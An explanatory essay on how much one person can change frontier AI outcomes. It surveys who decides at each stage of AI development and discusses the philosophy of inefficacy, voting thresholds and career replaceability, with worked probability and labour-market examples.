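# Can one person change how AI turns out? How the answer depends on role

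## What it means for one person to change an AI outcome

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. There are only a few, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. What these companies build, and what everyone else does with it, depends on many decisions by engineers, executives, directors, customers, legislators and voters. People disagree sharply about how much any one of these individuals can change.

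An AI outcome is a result that choices could alter, such as whether a company trains or releases a model, whether a law passes, or whether a catastrophe occurs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that the risks of AI depend heavily on what its builders choose and on the societies that govern them. He rejects the view, which he recalls some people holding, that AI development is a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

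In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) interprets Amodei as believing that good decisions inside the United States could make the risk from AI very small. Lifland thinks that safety would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, an American executive may have a lot of influence over one AI outcome (when his company starts training its next model) but little over another (whether anyone anywhere loses control of a far more capable system).

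### Who decides at each stage

Frontier models start with research that few people can do. In 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin estimates that a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Each of them can choose what to work on, or leave. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger TheZvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google in the autumn of 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Wiblin says a serious attempt at superintelligence needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines that originate from a handful of factories, so chipmakers and the cloud companies that rent out the chips also have some control over whether it happens.

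Then somebody has to commit money and computers to a training run. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities, and reinforcement learning then improves it by trial and error. Chief executives have announced changes of plan at both stages. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in August 2026 that the company had paused some reinforcement learning on its most advanced models until it could meet higher safety standards. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

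Investors fund all this, and they can sell their shares. Anthropic had joined the stock market only eleven days before Amodei's announcement, in a record offering that raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the news. The rise may reflect approval, but Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points to a second cause: a large index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

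Before a company releases a finished model to customers, it can use the model internally, and may use it to help build the next one. This stage gets little public attention and may matter a good deal. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic let examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI accounted for much of the change. Anthropic has since decided to wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

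Several people inside an AI company have a part in the decision to release a model, which is the decision outsiders notice. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, but Anthropic created a special class of shares for an outside body. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors.

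The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained twenty concessions from OpenAI before they let it become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission (that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity) when they make decisions about safety and security.

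National governments have also intervened at the release stage. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* notes that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by disabling both models for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Over the same period, Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

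Most people encounter AI through an organisation that has decided to use it. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality and how they would keep operating if a model became unavailable. Schools and public agencies make similar decisions. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who decides whether a tool belongs in the classroom. The teacher has considerable influence over how the model affects thirty children, despite having had no say in how it was made.

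Legislators can set the terms for all of these stages, though in the United States they have so far done so mainly state by state. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) reviews the first year of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and expects how California carries it out to affect AI governance well beyond the state. OpenAI (2026) has described how its practices line up with that act and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When Axios published *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* in September 2026, Congress had several bills before it, including one to ban superintelligence permanently, but no mandatory national framework was in force.

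There is no statute, but President Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the end of September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines that followed in December: an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and a first compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. A head of government can also discourage companies from slowing down, as Trump did weeks before the signing when he threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried.

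Voters choose who holds these offices. The essay *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* relies on the claim that an American president has many ways to control AI companies without new authority from Congress. If so, a primary election in a small state can indirectly affect the work of AI engineers.

### Difference made, discretion and role

The difference a person makes to an AI outcome is the probability of the outcome if the person acts, minus its probability if the person does not. Suppose an executive has doubts about a model that her colleagues want to release. If she stays silent, the release is 60% likely. If she objects, it is 45% likely. Her objection makes a difference of

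0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15,

which is to say that it takes fifteen percentage points off the chance of release.

A single outcome is not enough to show that her objection lowered the chance of release by fifteen percentage points. Imagine a hundred situations like hers, and that she objects in all of them. In forty-five, the release goes ahead and she seems to have achieved nothing. In the other fifty-five, she seems to have stopped it, but forty of those releases would not have gone ahead anyway. If we assume that her objection never causes a release, she changed the decision in the remaining fifteen, a little over a quarter of the cases where she seems to have succeeded.

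The number also depends on how one describes the outcome. Her fifteen points concern whether this company releases this model now. If the outcome is "some company releases a model this capable within the year", the difference she makes could be close to zero, since a rival may release one whatever she says. The question of replaceability is how far this is true.

In real cases, the hard part is estimating the probability of what would have happened otherwise, because that history never takes place. Anthropic's delay illustrates this. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, so outsiders have only the company's word for both the plan and the departure from it. The complaint has some force, but Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement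 there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches also concedes that something probably moved. It is even harder to say how much of the delay to credit to Amodei personally, since he writes that "we" decided.

Discretion is the range of decisions a person can take without anyone else's consent. It is not the same as the difference that person makes to the outcome. The executive in the example has no discretion over the release if her colleagues can overrule her, but she still lowers the probability of release. A chief executive may be free to start a training run without anyone's approval, yet make almost no difference by starting it if his deputy would have done so the next morning.

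A role is the position from which a person acts, together with the powers, information and audience that come with it. Lutnick's letter had an effect because he was Secretary of Commerce; the same letter from a retired banker would have gone unanswered. Most people have more than one role. An engineer at OpenAI also votes, may own shares, and has friends who ask her what she thinks of AI. Someone who resigns in protest loses the powers of one role but may gain a larger audience in another.

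### Can, know and ought

Arguments about individuals and AI often treat three questions as one: whether a person can change an AI outcome, whether the person can know this beforehand, and whether the person ought to try. Amodei's account of his own career touches on all three. By 2016 he was asking himself whether he ought to work in the field at all. Part of his answer was a claim about what people can change, that the size of the risk depends on choices. This claim does not establish that his own choices would change the risk, or in which direction.

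Dario Amodei and his critics disagree about whether his influence has made AI safer. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is for Anthropic to adopt responsible practices that recruits and customers reward, so that other companies copy them. He admits that being at the front gives a company more power to influence the others but also accelerates the whole field. TheZvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that a company that races in order to set an example leads others to race as well as to follow the example. Hardly anyone doubts that Anthropic's founders changed something, but they could not have known when they began whether they would lower the risk or raise it, and well-informed people still disagree about which they did.

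Knowing what effect an act would have does not settle whether to do it. An employee who wiped the files of a training run could be fairly sure of delaying the model but would still need to justify the sabotage. A person who cannot tell whether a letter to a senator will have any effect may still have good reason to write it, since the letter takes only an hour and a great deal may depend on the vote. Who is to blame for what has already happened is a separate question.

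### Two starting views

One common view is that a few people shape AI and the rest watch. Daly cites a figure that lends it support, Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes a handful of executives and officials who make the decisions in private meetings and answer to no one for them, while polls show that 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 63% favour a pause. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin with whether to build such machines at all, and that Amodei, perhaps more than anyone else, has already made that decision for everybody. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* expresses the mood bluntly, saying that "most of us can't do anything at all" to change the course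 of AI.

None of these writers is content with that. Austin wants a governance structure that represents the public, and the Transformer article calls for a broader movement. They describe who decides now, which doesn't show that nobody else could.

The opposing view is that the public as a whole has more influence than the companies. Wiblin thinks this is probably true, because politicians fear public opinion and governments have powers that no company can resist. He argues that the American government could stop a race to superintelligence with little difficulty if it truly made that its top priority. The writer Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), calls on voters and their representatives to take control from the companies immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that even Amodei has said AI leaders, himself included, should not decide the technology's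 future.

Both views draw on the same fact, that AI development depends on a few thousand experts and a handful of factories. This means that very few people control it, but also that a determined government would have few places to look. The two views disagree about whether the public will ever care enough to make its government determined. Wiblin concedes that it does not yet, and that each person's effect is modest, but his claim is about their combined effect. How much of that effect belongs to any one citizen depends in part on thresholds, the numbers of contributions at which a collective result changes, and on how likely one more letter or vote is to reach one.

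## When each contribution is small

A citizen who thinks of writing to her senator about an AI bill can easily talk herself out of it. Thousands of other people will write or stay silent whatever she does, and she cannot picture the senator changing his vote because of one more envelope. Philosophers call this the inefficacy argument. It takes the same form for a vote, a purchase or a signature on a petition:

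1. If enough people act in a certain way, the result will be better.
2. The result will be the same whether or not any particular one of them acts.
3. An act that leaves the result the same does nothing to help bring it about.
4. Nobody has a reason to do something for the sake of a result that it does nothing to help bring about.
5. So nobody has a reason to act in that way for the sake of the result.

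Every member of the group can reason the same way. If they all do, nobody acts, and they get a bad result that they could have prevented together.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that the result will be the same whether or not a particular person acts. He is defending consequentialism, the view that an act's results make it right or wrong, and the argument that one person's act changes nothing is especially awkward for that view. Nefsky, in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, thinks the result will sometimes be the same but the act may still help. Other philosophers look for duties that do not depend on making a difference.

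### Water, chickens and votes

Derek Parfit invented the best-known example in 1984. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses a version in which ten thousand men in a desert are in pain from thirst. Ten thousand people outside the desert each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. Someone will drive the cart into the desert and share out the water evenly. If everyone contributes, each man gets a pint. But one person's pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint to each man's share, no more than a drop, and it is hard to believe that anyone will feel less thirsty because of it.

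Kagan's main example is buying a chicken at the supermarket. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a shopper gains by eating it. If several hundred thousand people stopped buying chickens, the industry would raise far fewer. But the butcher doesn't order a replacement from the farm each time he sells one, so a single purchase seems to make no difference to any bird. Similarly, one more vote can change who wins an election only when the other votes are tied or one apart.

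Kagan treats two kinds of case separately. In the first, such as voting or buying a chicken, a single act usually changes nothing but occasionally changes a lot, because the count has reached a threshold. In the second, such as adding a pint of water to a cart for thirsty men, each act changes the amount in the cart, but perhaps never by enough for any of the men to notice.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

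Suppose that the butcher sends for a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who doesn't know how many he has sold today has a 1 in 25 chance of making the purchase that leads to a new order. If she does, the farm raises 25 more chickens. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken,

exactly as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every one he sold. Kagan admits that he has no idea how large the real number is. He doesn't need to know, because a larger crate makes the chance of triggering an order smaller and the order bigger in the same proportion.

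This first version wrongly suggests that only the 25th customer makes a difference, a mistake he goes on to correct. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken today, each of them makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered nothing if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy one, none of them does, not even the 25th or the 50th, because the butcher would still have ordered two crates after 66 sales. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A shopper who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of that at 1 in 25 too, so the answer is the same.

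In general, suppose that a result changes once for every *k* contributions, and that the average effect of a contribution is *a*. Each change is then worth *k* × *a*. If the count is equally likely to stand anywhere between two thresholds, the expected effect of one more contribution is

(1/*k*) × (*k* × *a*) = *a*.

The same sum works for letters. Imagine a legislator's office that takes up an issue after every 50 personal letters, giving it ten hours of staff time for each 50 that arrive by the end of the month. (This is a made-up rule; how real offices respond to letters is a question for experiments.) A citizen writes about an AI bill without knowing how many others have written. There is a 1 in 50 chance that her letter brings the month's total to a multiple of 50, and if it does, the bill gets another 600 minutes of attention. The expected effect is

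1/50 × 600 = 12 minutes,

which is also the average, since 50 letters produce 600 minutes. Forty-nine times out of fifty, her letter will change nothing. Whether an expected twelve minutes of an aide's attention is worth an hour of writing is an ordinary practical question, and the answer depends on what the aide is likely to do with them.

Kagan rejects the shortcut of crediting each of the fifty writers with a fiftieth of the ten hours, because a person's share of what a group achieves is not the difference that person made. If five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each one's share is five lives. But if one of the five could have saved someone else in the meantime, she would have done more good by leaving.

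### Knowing where the count stands

The twelve-minute figure depends on the writer not knowing whether their own contribution will make a difference. Kagan accepts this. If a shopper learned for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens today, she would know that her own purchase made no difference, so its expected effect on chickens would be zero. But Kagan thinks people rarely know such things.

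Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that they often know enough. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. Crossing that threshold would therefore add 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, the chance that it takes the month's sales to exactly 18,001 would have to be 1 in 5,000. Anyone who knows Richard's sales history knows the chance is far smaller.

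The unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs changes in demand before they affect how many shirts Richard prints. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have buffers at every stage, as when a supermarket's unsold meat goes into dog food. If there is sure to be even a little slack at each stage, a single purchase is very unlikely to affect production. He adds that any effect may be small. American ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, so a purchase that raised the price by a cent would hardly change the size of their herds.

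The letter writer is in a similar position if she has a friend in the office. Suppose that it is the last day of the month, that the friend tells her ten letters have arrived, and that the count starts again from zero tomorrow. For her letter to matter, exactly 39 other people would have to write today. If she puts the chance of that at 1 in 100,000, the expected effect of her letter is

1/100,000 × 600 = 0.006 minutes,

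about a third of a second. The office has the same rule as before, and only her information is different. Information can also point the other way. Had the friend told her that 49 letters were in and that nobody else would write, her letter would have been worth the full ten hours.

Suppose that the office never resets its count. She can then infer almost nothing from the ten letters received so far about where the total will stand when the bill comes to a vote, and the expected effect goes back to about twelve minutes. Hedden replies to Budolfson along these lines in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. He argues that buffers move thresholds further apart but do not remove them. To know that a purchase is pointless, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds now are and what everyone else will do, and Hedden doubts that even chicken industry experts know this over the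 long run. Ranchers who keep their herds the same size this year may have less money for next year's herds. Hedden concedes that no argument could show that the expected effect is large whatever a person's evidence, but he thinks people usually know little enough for it to be large.

Richard Yetter Chappell similarly argues in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that one can be confident a threshold is far away only if other people's behaviour is predictable, and that it is less predictable when a social movement is trying to change it. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be very unsure how many others will soon do the same. This probably applies more to letters about AI than to purchases of chicken, because public attention to AI changes quickly.

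In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell also argues that if buffers made one person's effort pointless, they would give the group a reason not to bother either. That seems right if the buffer is too large for as many people as might realistically join, but wrong for a group that can organise. If 5,000 extra customers agreed to buy Richard's T-shirts in the same month, he would print 5,000 more, though any one of them buying alone would have achieved nothing. Someone who knows that the office has ten letters and a day to go would do better to look for 39 other writers than to send only her own letter.

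Kagan's average is more applicable when a person's uncertainty about the final count is large compared with the distance between thresholds. If the month's total could be anything from 100 to 600 letters, and the office responds to every 50, the average is about right. Richard's customers are unsure of his sales by only about 2,000, and the threshold is another 2,000 above the top of that range, so the average is no guide to the effect of one purchase. An office that responds only when it gets ten thousand letters would be more like Richard's case.

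### The chance that one vote decides an election

Elections are a good place to estimate such chances, because polls show roughly how far the count is from the threshold. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) used state forecasts from a week before the 2008 US presidential election. Under the Electoral College, one vote can decide the presidency only by deciding a state whose electors the winner needs, so they multiplied the probability that a state would be necessary for victory by the probability that its vote would be tied in that event. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, one vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Gelman (2008), in a note with the same title, put the national average at 1 in 60 million. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*,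 also estimated about 1 in 10 million for close elections such as 1992, varying roughly tenfold between states.

Some estimates of a vote's value are far smaller. In *Why You Should Vote* (2020), Zach Barnett quotes a calculation by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who supposes that a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the public, that about 122 million people vote, and that each has a 50.5% chance of supporting the candidate. On these assumptions, the expected value of one vote is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰.

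This calculation is flawed because it treats the voters as 122 million independent tosses of a slightly biased coin. With so many tosses, the candidate's share would almost never differ from 50.5% by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point, and a tie requires a difference of half a point. Real forecasters are unsure of the share itself, often by several points. *Utilitarianism and Voting* notes that the same model puts the chance of an upset at 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, although underdogs do sometimes win. The model is also extremely sensitive to the coin's bias. Toby Ord reports in *Casting the decisive vote* that models of random voting have given answers from 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ up to roughly 1 in the square root of the number of voters, which would be about 1 in 11,000 here. Changing the coin's probability of heads from 50% to 50.5% is roughly enough to move from the larger chance to the smaller.

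If we use Gelman's figures instead, the same $33 billion gives one vote an expected value of $550 on the national average and $3,300 in New Mexico. Both values depend on the $33 billion, which Brennan made up. But they show why a 1 in 60 million chance can be worth taking seriously when the result affects a whole country, even though it would be worth ignoring if little were at stake. A voter in a safe state is closer to the letter writer who knows that the count stands at ten. Hedden accepts that voting differs from buying chickens in this way, and that expected effects will not always favour voting.

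Chappell argues in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) that one vote can matter even if courts would settle any very close election, because a system cannot respond to large changes and ignore every one of the small changes that make them up. If a margin of 500 votes is enough to keep an election out of court, one vote can be the difference between 499 and 500.

A voter may also be wrong about which result is better. If she is only 60% sure that she has picked the better candidate, and would do as much harm if wrong as good if right, she should multiply the expected value of her vote by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which reduces the $550 to $110. The same adjustment applies to a letter supporting an AI law that might backfire. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell complains that people often switch from "your vote makes no difference" to "you can't tell who would be better"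 without noticing that they have changed the argument. Doubts about which candidate is better would matter just as much to a voter who was certain to decide the election.

### When there may be no threshold

Parfit's thirsty men present a harder problem, since there may be no point at which one more drop begins to matter. Kagan replies that such cases are impossible. He considers a torture machine, also adapted from Parfit, with a thousand switches and a different person at each. One switch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause agony. Suppose we ask the victim whether he is in pain before the first switch is flipped and again after each one. At first he says no. If no switch made a difference he could perceive, his answer would never change. But after a thousand switches he says yes, so at least one must have made a perceptible difference, and each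 of the torturers may have flipped it.

This closely resembles the ancient sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if you remove enough grains, no heap remains. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, reports Nefsky's reply to Kagan that the sorites is a real paradox everyone has to face, and that nobody can use it to prove there is a sharp threshold. If the boundary between being in pain and not being in pain is vague, there may be no particular switch that takes someone across it, and no particular pint that makes a suffering man comfortable.

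Hedden argues that if each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, just as people in a row must all be the same height if each is exactly as tall as the next. Since the last state is much worse, at least one step must make the pain worse, even if the victim notices no change at any step. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, Chappell similarly attributes the puzzle to vague words. "Thirsty" is vague, but a man's thirst can change by degrees.

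This seems a better reply than Kagan's, though it requires accepting that pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to tell, which Kagan finds hard to believe. It also leaves open how much each act matters. Nefsky describes a version with a single victim, in which each torturer adds, in expectation, a fifth of a barely perceptible difference in pain and gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. Weighing expected effects seems to make them all innocent. Chappell answers in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* that this depends on details, such as how long the pain lasts. He says that if a thousand massages do add up to more than the victim's suffering, the puzzle is whether many small pleasures can outweigh one person's agony, which has nothing to do with inefficacy.

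Most legislators' offices probably have no rule about fifty letters. A chief of staff may come to feel that people back home are worried about AI without any particular letter convincing her. But the chance that she raises the subject at the next staff meeting can still rise gradually as letters arrive. If 500 letters raise that chance by 20 percentage points, they raise it by an average of 0.04 points each, so they can't all have zero effect. Their effects may be unequal, though. If she makes up her mind after the first hundred letters, the rest may add almost nothing, and a later writer who knows this shouldn't claim to have had the average effect.

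### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky thinks that a person can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. Her own solution therefore does not rely on the chance of making a difference, which she thinks is sometimes zero and sometimes too small to matter in practice. She suggests that many people who supported Hillary Clinton for president in 2016 thought a vote for Clinton made small but real progress towards getting Clinton elected. They probably didn't imagine that they would change who won. Nefsky thinks they were right that such a vote made progress.

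She does not count every contribution as progress. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* describes two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. If the machine already holds eight dollars and nobody can find another four, a further dollar adds to the total but feeds nobody. Roughly, she thinks an act can help only if the result might still come about partly through acts of that kind, and might still fail for lack of them.

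By this standard, a citizen who doesn't know whether the office will get enough letters can help by writing, however unlikely her letter is to be the one that brings the count to fifty. If she knows that the count cannot reach fifty before it resets, her letter cannot help. Nefsky similarly says that a person who is certain nobody else will add a pint of water has no reason to add one. If the office is sure to get hundreds more letters than it needs, another letter is like the extra dollar.

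If Nefsky is right, the inefficacy argument fails even when a person's act makes no difference, because it wrongly assumes that such an act cannot help. But accepting her view does not make the result more likely, and the view does not measure how much an act helps. Someone with a free evening who is deciding whether to write a letter, phone a voter or give money to a campaign still has to estimate expected effects. Some philosophers also doubt that helping in this sense is enough to create a duty. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, holds that a person is obliged to contribute only if she can raise the probability of the result to an appropriate extent. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, argues that Nefsky has not identified the reason people have to help.

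Her account does fit most people's judgments of a whole life better than their judgments of a single act. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms Lavish, who takes her SUV out for fun most Sundays and flies away for weekends, with Ms Green, who uses hardly any energy but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, their expected effects are equal, so anyone who judges each drive by its expected effect must condemn both or neither. Nefsky thinks that Lavish is doing wrong and Green is not, because the duty is to hold back enough of the time, and no single drive determines whether someone has done so. A similar duty to take part in politics would not require a citizen to write every letter that might help, but a citizen who never wrote one would probably be failing in it.

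All these cases concern small contributions. Even a large contribution may make no difference if the person is replaceable, a problem Venkatesh calls pre-emption.

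## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

An engineer with rare skills may know that her work matters to the model she is building. She can still say that if she turned the job down, another engineer would take it. Her employer has a similar excuse, that a rival will build the model if this company doesn't. An American official can add that if every American company stopped, China would carry on. Each claims to be replaceable and concludes that what they do makes no difference.

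An engineer, her company and her country can each be replaceable to a different degree. Suppose her refusal would set the company back eight days, and its American rivals would make up for three-quarters of any time it lost. The most advanced American models would then arrive two days later. If Chinese companies made up for half of that, the worldwide delay would be one day. Her effect shrinks at each step, but it disappears only if others fully make up for the loss at one of them.

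### Glover's weapons scientist

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to carry out this research, but he says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover observes that the excuse would also cover a hired killer or a guard at a gas chamber, since someone else will always be willing to take the job. Few people would accept it from a hired killer, but anyone who judges acts by their results, as Glover mostly does, needs to explain what is wrong with it.

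A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this doesn't help, for a reason he takes from David Lyons. The scientist proposes only that a biologist should take a weapons job when an equally good biologist would otherwise take it, and if everyone did that, the results would be no worse than before. If we don't let him consider what other people will do, the test becomes dangerous to follow. A country might disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, and be destroyed by a neighbour that kept its weapons.

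Glover's own reply is that the scientist has counted only one result of taking the job. If he turned it down, he could look for more useful research, while his replacement probably wouldn't have chosen work by its usefulness. Accepting would make weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and refusing on principle would make it a little less so. Refusing would also let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job planning to work slowly, he would have to deceive his employers every day, and Glover doubts that people can lie habitually in one part of their lives without the habit spreading to others.

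These side effects can also start what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person's act makes the next person more likely to do the same. A currency collapses this way when sellers frighten other holders into selling. Refusals could spread in the same way in a small profession, though Glover warns that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

Glover admits that the side effects will not always be enough reason to refuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by taking the job. Many people would still want him to refuse, and Glover names their view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like this but doubts that they are always right, because other people may suffer when they refuse to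 take part.

### The surgeon and the philanthropist

Around 2012, the argument became popular among people choosing careers, with surgeons as the usual example. Jeff Kaufman, in *Replaceability* (2012), estimates that a surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week from age 25 to 70 performs about 4,000. If she retires at 47, she leaves about 2,000 of those operations undone. But the patients don't die, because her colleagues work longer hours until the hospital hires someone else.

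The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, used replaceability to compare charity work with earning money to give away. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he imagines that Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker and that the next-best applicant would save nine, so her taking the job saves only one more life a week. If she instead took a lucrative job and gave away most of her pay, nearly all the good her donations did would be additional, because hardly anyone else who might have had that job would have done the same.

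MacAskill extended this to jobs that do harm. An oil company will fill its engineering posts anyway, so Sophie could work there, cause no more pollution than her replacement would have, and donate her salary. He pointed to Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Critics worried about how such reasoning might affect people in practice. According to a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, a banker who donates can feel wholly responsible for the good but less responsible for the harm, because he shares that responsibility with all his colleagues.

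80,000 Hours later changed its emphasis. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Benjamin Todd (2015) apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is typically close to zero. He still thought people usually achieve less than they appear to, but said nobody knows how much less. An employer that loses its first choice may hire nobody. If it does hire, the replacement may be much worse, because good candidates are often scarce. A person who misses out on one job also takes another, so the effects spread to other employers.

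Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement, because the replacement leaves a gap elsewhere that someone else fills, and so on down a chain. By 2015, he worried that this comparison had discouraged people from taking useful jobs. If half of what a person does in a job would not have happened without them, a harmful job still does half its apparent harm and a useful one half its apparent good. Todd added that most non-consequentialist theories, which hold that results are not all that matters, forbid shooting someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway. Consequentialists have other reasons to avoid a harmful job, since it could damage a person's character and reputation or encourage others to do the same.

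### How many jobs one person adds

Economics offers a way to estimate how much of a person's work others would do if that person didn't take the job. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014) asks how many jobs a field gains, on average, when one more person joins it. The answer depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in pay. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers increase their staff when wages fall by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work shrinks when wages fall by 1%.

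Suppose that a field has 1,000 workers and one more person joins. At the old wage there is now one worker too many, so the wage drops very slightly, by *x* per cent. Employers respond by creating 10*dx* jobs (*dx* per cent of 1,000), and 10*sx* other people leave or never enter. The wage stops falling when the new jobs and the departures together make room for the newcomer:

10*dx* + 10*sx* = 1.

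The number of new jobs, 10*dx*, is therefore

*d*/(*d* + *s*).

If *d* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the newcomer adds 1/1.5 = 0.67 of a job and displaces a third of a worker, because employers respond strongly to the lower wage and other workers are fairly reluctant to leave. If *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, she adds 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 of a job and displaces two-thirds of a worker. When someone quits, the field shrinks by the same fraction of a job, and other workers fill the rest. As with the butcher's crates of chickens, the fraction is an average over many cases, and in most of them one person's arrival may change nothing.

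The formula assumes a market with many employers and many similar workers. Some fields, such as barrister training in Britain, have a fixed number of places, so one more applicant adds no barristers. At the other extreme, an employer may hire everyone it can find who is good enough. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example and concludes that a person who joins such a firm takes nobody else's place. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that if more good people enter finance, firms will probably become choosier over time, which brings the result back towards the formula. Todd, commenting on the same post, guessed that one entrant adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job in most markets.

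O'Keeffe-O'Donovan warns that economists know little about these elasticities in particular industries, so any figure for AI engineers is a guess. A capable but ordinary programmer who turns down a frontier AI company is probably easy to replace, since many programmers could move there from other software firms. That makes *s* high. Rob Wiblin estimates that only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and a company that loses one of them can't get another simply by paying a little more. For them, the fraction may be close to one. The argument that someone else would do it anyway is therefore weakest for the people whose work most plausibly matters.

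### Delay, skill and values

Even a company that always finds a replacement loses something. Suppose that an engineer is considering a job for four years, that the company would need six months to fill it without her, and that the replacement would get 90% as much done. By accepting, she gives the company six months of work that it would otherwise have lost, plus a tenth of the other 42 months:

6 + 0.1 × 42 = 10.2 months.

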